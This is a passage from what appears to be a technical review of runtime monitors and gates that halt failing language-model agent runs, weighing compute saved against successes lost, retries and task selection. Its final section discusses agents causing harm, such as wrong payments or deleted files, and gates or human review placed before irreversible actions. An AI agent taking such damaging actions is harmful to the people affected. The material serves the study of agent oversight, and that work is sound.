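where *π* is the overall success rate. Because the regression considers the scores together, it can learn that a repeated warning adds little, which addresses the problem of counting one warning six times.

An estimated ratio may not be an exact e-process, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from calibration data instead of using 1/*α*. They base it on the highest ratio in each successful calibration run, with a binomial bound to allow for sampling error. Limiting false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 successful runs, the same minimum as for certifying a cascade.

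Across six datasets and three agents, the method caught more failures than a threshold on the same detector's current score, even when the researchers set both thresholds the same way. This is the closest existing test of whether memory helps, but it leaves open whether memory would help a cascade. The version without memory used one threshold for all steps, while the method computes its ratio from a new regression at each step, which also adjusts for how scores normally change during a run. Separate gates make that adjustment too, so the method's advantage over them might be smaller.

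### Learning when to stop

A system can also learn its stopping rule from recorded runs. FIRMBOUND, the backward-induction system mentioned earlier, sets a different threshold for each step, while ALERT\*, another system that Baidya and colleagues tested, uses reinforcement learning to learn when to stop. Under such a rule, a score of 0.7 can justify a stop at one step but not at another. The rule can use information about earlier steps only if the predictor or the rule's other inputs preserve it.

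Baidya and colleagues built a predictor that keeps the few strongest pieces of evidence so far instead of summing all of it. This suits failures in which only a few turns are revealing, because in a sum, twenty uneventful turns could cancel out one clear sign of trouble. They tested the predictor with and without this memory, using a simple threshold each time. With the memory, the best accuracy rose from 0.695 to 0.813 on customer-support dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.797 on appointment-booking dialogues, but only from 0.925 to 0.946 on ALFWorld.

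Even without the memory, the predictor received a numerical summary of the whole history. A detector can therefore have earlier evidence and still fail to use it well, which weakens the main argument for separate gates.

### The case for separate gates

Arguably, a probe doesn't need a tally, because the agent's hidden state already reflects everything in its context. The example with six warnings works only because the detector sees one round at a time. A detector that used the whole history perfectly would give failure probabilities of 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% after successive warnings, and a gate that stops runs above 80% would stop this one at the third warning. If such a detector stayed at 67% for six rounds, the later rounds must have contained no new evidence, and multiplying the six scores together would be a mistake.

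Ruan and colleagues found some support for this, since features that summarised earlier rounds added nothing to their probes. But those features were weak, and the researchers did not try the probe's own earlier scores instead. A linear probe that reads one layer will miss some of what the hidden state contains. Averaging its scores would cancel some of the resulting errors if they vary from round to round, but not if they come from the difficulty of the task, because they will then be much the same at every round.

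Separate gates are also simple to calibrate, since the operator only has to sort the scores of successful runs at each round. Dubey and Sadhuka and colleagues calibrate their tallies almost as simply, by sorting the highest score in each run.

More importantly, separate gates let the operator control when the recall budget is used. In the warning example, the fourth-warning rule loses 0.8% of successes at round 4, 2.3% at round 5 and 4.0% at round 6. The operator didn't choose that division, and it is a poor one if failures are already recognisable at round 1. Separate gates also work better for short runs, such as the many in Ruan and colleagues' experiments that ended within two rounds, because a tally can't accumulate much evidence in that time. It can accumulate more with coding agents, whose runs often last dozens of steps.

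An operator can combine the two designs by giving each gate a score that includes the past:

*g<sub>r</sub>* = *a<sub>r</sub>f<sub>r</sub>* + *b<sub>r</sub>T*<sub>*r*−1</sub>,

where *f<sub>r</sub>* is the probe's current score and *T*<sub>*r*−1</sub> summarises the earlier ones, for example as an average or a CUSUM total. A logistic regression on recorded runs can choose the weights *a<sub>r</sub>* and *b<sub>r</sub>*. If the earlier scores add nothing, *b<sub>r</sub>* should come out close to zero, which leaves ordinary separate gates. The methods for setting thresholds, dividing the budget and certifying recall stay the same, because they need only one score per run at each gate. The operator does have to fit the weights on different runs from those that set the thresholds.

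None of these studies compares a cascade with a tally using the same detector, the same runs and the same success recall. Ruan and colleagues' recorded probe scores would be enough for this comparison. Keeping earlier scores would be worthwhile if six gates saved more compute with the combined scores than with the current scores alone. Dividing the budget would still be worthwhile if six thresholds on the combined scores saved more than a single threshold for the whole run. Measuring within-task AUC for both kinds of score would also show whether the tally accumulates evidence about the run or just counts the task's difficulty six times.

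## What stopping a run is worth

The results so far mostly measure how much compute gates save at a given success recall. Ruan and colleagues counted saved tokens but did not measure money, waiting time, or what an operator could achieve by spending those tokens on retries. The value of a cascade depends on these things and on how much a lost success matters.

### Successes per token

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks once each and would solve 70% of them without gates. A success recall of 90% means the gates stop 70 of the 700 runs that would have succeeded, so the agent solves 630 tasks and its success rate falls to 63%. If the gates also save 30% of the tokens, the 1,000 attempts use as many tokens as 700 average runs without gates. The agent then solves 0.90 tasks with the tokens of one such run, instead of 0.70, a 29% increase.

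In general, gates multiply the number of successes per token by

*D* / (1 − *s*),

where *D* is success recall and *s* the share of tokens saved. This is above 1 only if the gates save a larger share of the tokens than they lose of the successes. Skipping a random tenth of the tasks gives exactly 1. At the 90% target, the cascades in TextCraft and WebShop reach about 1.2 to 2.3. The ALFWorld cascade for Qwen3-1.7B, which kept 96.0% of successes and saved 4.3% of tokens, reaches 1.003.

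The ratio can keep rising as the operator accepts fewer solved tasks. The rates that Wang and colleagues report for their FailFast monitor on Qwen3.6-27B imply a ratio of 1.20 at the 5% limit on false aborts, with 317 solved tasks instead of 333, and a ratio of 1.49 at the 25% limit, with only 253 solved. An operator with a long queue of similar tasks can use the saved tokens on the next ones and solve more in total, but one with a fixed list of 500 tasks solves 80 fewer at the 25% limit.

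### The price of a lost success

With a fixed list, gates are worthwhile only if the saved tokens are worth more than the lost tasks. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the operator saves the cost of 300 average runs and loses 70 solved tasks, which is 4.3 runs per task. The gates therefore pay only if a solved task is worth less than that. If *q* is the agent's success rate and *C̄* the average cost of a run, the limit on the value *v* of a solved task is

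*v* < *s* *C̄* / (*q*(1 − *D*)).

This limit can be very low. The GPT-5.6 Luna coding runs that Liang and colleagues monitored cost about 7 cents each, and 4.3 of them cost 29 cents. Someone who needs a software issue fixed would rarely give up a working fix to save 29 cents. Stopping makes more sense when runs are expensive, or when no single task matters much.

The earlier break-even formula by Ruan and colleagues divides the initial cost, *C*<sub>data</sub>, by what the gates save per run after the monitoring cost, *C*<sub>mon</sub>. It leaves out lost successes. Including them gives

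*N* = *C*<sub>data</sub> / (*s* *C̄* − *C*<sub>mon</sub> − *q*(1 − *D*)*v*).

The gates in the earlier example saved 30% and broke even after about 2,860 runs. If they also lose 70 of every 1,000 tasks, they break even after about 11,400 runs when a solved task is worth three runs, and they never break even when it is worth four.

### Choosing tasks instead of stopping runs

Besides stopping failing runs, an operator with a limited number of tokens can avoid starting them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two approaches by replaying recorded coding runs. Their simulated operator tries to solve as many different tasks as possible with a fixed number of tokens. Each time the operator picks a task, the simulation draws one of the recorded runs of that task at random, subtracts the tokens it used from the budget and records whether it succeeded. Solved tasks leave the pool, and the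 operator can try unsolved ones again.

The simplest policy, round-robin, takes the tasks in turn. A static ranking starts with the tasks on which another model had the highest success rate per expected token used. Thompson sampling also uses the results of its own attempts. It keeps a probability distribution over each task's success rate, starting with Beta(1 + *a*, 1 + *b*) if the other model succeeded *a* times and failed *b* times. It draws a value from every distribution, divides each value by the task's average token use, attempts the task with the highest result and updates that task's distribution.

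With 2 million tokens and runs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, round-robin solved 53.0 tasks on average, Thompson sampling 162.0 and the static ranking 166.6. A policy given every task's true success rate solved 172.9. The other model's history was so useful because mostly the same tasks were hard for both models (their success rates had a correlation of 0.863). On SWE-rebench, where the histories came from a different agent setup, Thompson sampling solved more tasks without them (52.5) than with them (46.1).

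The researchers then added stopping, using runs by Laguna-XS.2. They tuned the thresholds on 250 tasks and tested them on another 250. Their version of Automata monitored the runs, checking each one once, after five turns. Stopping runs without choosing tasks solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, depending on the token budget, and did no better than round-robin. Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with the monitor than without it, but the 95% intervals for these differences all included zero, so the experiment doesn't show that the monitor either helped or harmed.

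One assumption in this simulation favored stopping. The operator could retry a task after a false abort, so the abort wasted only the tokens used up to that point.

### How good the monitor would have to be

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also simulated better monitors, setting their within-task AUC at the fifth turn. Adding such a monitor to Thompson sampling began to help at an AUC of about 0.93 with 5 million tokens and about 0.84 with 10 million. If the monitor's mistakes were concentrated on harder tasks, it needed an AUC between 0.90 and 1.00. The early monitors they had measured reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

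On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at token budgets of 2 to 10 million, and became useful only at 25 million. This is probably because an operator with few tokens attempts only the easiest tasks, where few runs fail. If 95% of the attempted runs succeed and all runs are equally long, a perfect monitor can save less than 5% of the tokens. With more tokens, the operator finishes the easy tasks and attempts harder ones, so the monitor has more failing runs to stop.

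The required AUC doesn't apply directly to a cascade, because the simulated monitors had only one chance to stop a run, at a fixed turn. A cascade could stop some runs early and wait for better evidence on others. The poor result for stopping alone also reflects a weak monitor, since the rebuilt Automata had a pooled AUC of only 0.565 after one turn on the Llama agents' runs. All of the results come from recorded runs, and no runs were stopped live.

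The simulated operator also has advantages that a real one may lack. It can abandon a task for an easier one, which a service that has to answer every request can't do. It also knows each task's average token cost, which the researchers calculated from all the recordings. A real operator would have to estimate both the cost and the difficulty of new tasks.

When an operator can choose which tasks to run, it makes sense to do that first. That choice already uses most of a detector's information about difficulty, so the gates have to catch failures that difficulty doesn't predict. It is unclear whether Ruan and colleagues' probes can do this, because nobody has published their within-task AUC.

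### Retrying stopped runs

An operator who can't choose easier tasks can use the saved tokens to try again. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for the effect of any intervention on the success rate. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without it, *r* the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. Then

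change in success rate = *p r* − (1 − *p*) *d*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). If the operator stops runs and does nothing else, *r* is zero and the success rate can only fall. In the example with 1,000 tasks, it falls by 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues combined FailFast with two kinds of retry. A cold restart begins the task again from scratch. Their own method, RestartSmart, also begins with an empty history, but the agent can inspect, apply or discard the code edits from the stopped run. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the extra tokens used, as a percentage of what the agent would use without stopping. The last column shows the extra tokens per additional task solved, in units of one average run.

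| Agent (share solved without stopping) | Limit on false aborts | Retry | Solved | Extra tokens | Runs per extra solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (48.2%) | 10% | Cold | 50.8% | 12.1% | 4.7 |
| | 10% | RestartSmart | 52.2% | 36.9% | 9.2 |
| | 25% | Cold | 49.8% | 12.1% | 7.6 |
| | 25% | RestartSmart | 52.0% | 39.2% | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (66.6%) | 10% | Cold | 67.2% | 17.8% | 29.7 |
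| | 10% | RestartSmart | 69.8% | 30.3% | 9.5 |
| | 25% | Cold | 66.8% | 18.2% | 91.0 |
| | 25% | RestartSmart | 71.8% | 43.8% | 8.4 |
| Gemma4-31B (62.2%) | 10% | Cold | 64.0% | 7.2% | 4.0 |
| | 10% | RestartSmart | 65.2% | 20.5% | 6.8 |
| | 25% | Cold | 63.6% | 9.8% | 7.0 |
| | 25% | RestartSmart | 65.2% | 36.9% | 12.3 |

Every version of restarting solved more tasks than letting all the runs finish, but also used more tokens, so the method no longer saved compute. RestartSmart always solved the most tasks, but cold restarts used fewer extra tokens per extra solved task for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B. Wang and colleagues did not test using the same extra tokens for second complete attempts, which would require some way to choose between the two results.

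With Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% limit, the monitor stopped 114 runs that would have failed and 80 that would have succeeded. Cold restarts solved 23 of the 114 but failed on 22 of the 80, for a net gain of one task. RestartSmart solved 33 of the 114 and failed on only seven of the 80, for a net gain of 26. By the formula, cold restarts help this agent only if it fails on more than 32.4% of tasks, and it failed on 33.4%. With RestartSmart, that threshold drops to 9.6%.

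A false abort is much less harmful if the operator retries the task, because even a cold restart recovered 58 of the 80 successes. An operator who retries can therefore use a much looser threshold than one who doesn't. Wang and colleagues left out the 5% limit in this part of the study because it stopped too few runs for restarts to make much difference.

These counts also show how much a run's outcome depends on the task. Cold restarts succeeded 73% of the time when the stopped run would have succeeded and 20% when it would have failed. Cold restarts inherit nothing from the stopped run, so apart from chance, the difference must come from the tasks. A gate that mostly detects task difficulty therefore sends the operator's retries to the tasks where they are least likely to work.

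RestartSmart uses more tokens partly because it doesn't stop a run as soon as the alarm sounds. It waits for the agent to make its next edit and then go five steps without making another. Stopping immediately gave the new run unfinished edits, and the share of false aborts that the restart failed to recover rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

### When to restart

A run doesn't have to be hopeless before a restart makes sense. If it still has a 20% chance of success but a fresh run would have 45%, the operator should restart it. Shen and colleagues compare the prefix value *V*(*h<sub>t</sub>*), the chance that the current run still succeeds, with *R*(*x*, *B* − *t*), the chance that a fresh run of task *x* succeeds within the steps that remain from a total of *B*. Their rule restarts at the first step where

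*R*(*x*, *B* − *t*) − *V*(*h<sub>t</sub>*) ≥ 0.10.

On recorded runs by Qwen3.6-27B, they estimated that this rule would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Waiting until the certified point of no return would raise it to only 0.53, because the new run would have fewer steps left. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower the success rate by 0.07, because it also discards runs that were going well. Restarting where a language model judge marked the first mistake would lower the success rate by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge.

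They also tested the rule with 240 real restarts of 30 failed runs, after an average of seven steps. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, below the estimate of 45% but above the 26% that continuing the old runs would have achieved. Very early restarts can help if the operator knows which runs to restart.

Identifying those runs took hundreds of continuations per run, so the result is closer to an upper limit for detectors that use little compute than a practical method. The estimate of 0.57 also assumes that the rule never restarts a run that would have succeeded. Only the 21 of 150 tasks with mixed results are affected, so a gain of 0.13 on those tasks would raise the overall success rate by just under two percentage points. For the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, the estimated gain was only 0.05, because its fresh runs often failed too.

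### Accurate critics that reduce success

Some systems try to correct a run instead of stopping it. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model, called a critic, to predict failure. It reached an AUC of 0.94 on tasks it was not trained on. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's history.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, even the best version of this lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3%, and Qwen-3-8B lost 2.3 points. All three agents did worse on GAIA, a harder set of assistant tasks. The only statistically significant gain was on ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

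The formula explains why ALFWorld was different. In a trial on 50 tasks, the interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and this one failed about 89%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a trial like this before deployment, mainly to find out when not to intervene.

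They conclude that the agent's response to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. That may be right, especially for MiniMax-M2.1, but the AUC of 0.94 compares steps from runs of just 21 test tasks, so it may partly reflect which tasks were hard. A critic that detects hard tasks can have a high AUC and still interrupt the wrong runs. Wang and colleagues had a similar result with SWE-PRM, a system in which a larger model advises the agent. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's solve rate by 4.2 percentage points but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2.

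### Asking the agent

An operator could also ask the agent itself to estimate its progress instead of using a separate detector. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7. They then showed each model its own run up to each turn and asked how many more tokens it would need, or whether the task had become impossible.

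Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a 4.2-point fall means a success recall of about 92%. These savings look larger than those reported by Ruan and colleagues partly because they leave out the tokens used by successful runs.

GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most and also had the highest false-abort rate, wrongly answering "impossible" at 6.6% of the turns in successful runs. The share of successful runs lost can be higher, because one wrong answer at any turn stops the run.

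The large savings are hard to reconcile with another result. On failed runs, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the tokens, and most of the switches to "impossible" came in the last fifth, too late to save half of a run. Some runs may have had an early "impossible" that the model later reversed, which would still have stopped them. GPT-5.2 Instant stopped only 124 of its 215 failed runs, so a saving of 64% across all of them would require the stopped runs to be unusually long.

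The savings don't account for the tokens used in asking the questions. Lin and colleagues asked their questions on recorded runs so that the answers wouldn't add to the tokens they were measuring, but a live system would use extra tokens for an answer at every turn.

### Gates before irreversible actions

*BAGEN* includes a simulated warehouse where the agent orders stock. Each order commits money and storage space, so stopping a bad run there saves these as well as tokens. When an agent can do damage, preventing that damage may be the main reason to stop the run.

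Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), from a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, names three factors that determine how much monitoring an agent needs:

- **Stakes** are how serious a failure would be. They are high if the agent handles financial data or affects someone's health, and low if it summarises text.
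- **Reversibility** is how easily someone could undo the action. Payments, deleted records and sent messages are hard to undo, while changes in a test environment are easy.
- **Affordances** are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions.

The framework calls for checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single check catches every kind of failure. It doesn't say how to divide a budget among them, but the earlier rule for choosing between stopping and waiting, which weighs a run's remaining compute against the price of losing a likely success, needs only one more term. Stopping is then worth

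*R<sub>r</sub>*(*s*) + *H<sub>r</sub>*(*s*) − *λ p<sub>r</sub>*(*s*),

where *H<sub>r</sub>*(*s*) is the expected harm that stopping now would still prevent, in the same units as compute.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs of 10 units of compute each, and every run ends with a payment. Ten of the payments would be wrong, and each of those would do harm equivalent to 2,000 units of compute. The operator is willing to stop 20 good runs by mistake. A gate after the first unit catches one of the ten bad runs, so it stops 21 runs in total, which saves 21 × 9 = 189 units of compute and prevents 2,000 units of harm. A gate just before the payment, with 2 units left, catches six. It saves only 26 × 2 = 52 units of compute but prevents 12,000 units of harm. An operator who counted only compute would choose the first gate and let nine of the ten wrong payments through.

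Waiting for better evidence is also useful here only until the agent acts. The clearest sign of a wrong payment may be the receipt, but *H<sub>r</sub>* has dropped to zero by then. It is therefore better to tie such a gate to the action than to a fixed round, so that it checks the run whenever the agent is about to pay, delete or send something. An agent that takes several such actions needs a gate before each, and these gates all share one recall budget.

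The detector also has to predict more than whether the agent will complete its task, because an agent can succeed and still do damage on the way, for example by deleting files that someone else needed. A probe trained only on success and failure would learn to let such runs continue. Stopping a run can also do damage, if the agent has deleted the old records but not yet written the new ones.

The gate can also pass the decision to a person instead of ending the run, an option Partnership on AI includes. A false alarm then delays the run and takes some of that person's attention, but doesn't lose a run that would have succeeded. This allows a looser threshold, as long as the alarms don't become so frequent that people stop reading them.

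A gate meant to stop harmful runs is hard to evaluate because such runs are usually rare. The operator can measure how many good runs the gate stops, because recorded successes are plentiful. But if the gate catches six of ten harmful runs in a test, the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful runs it would catch in future is 26% to 88%.
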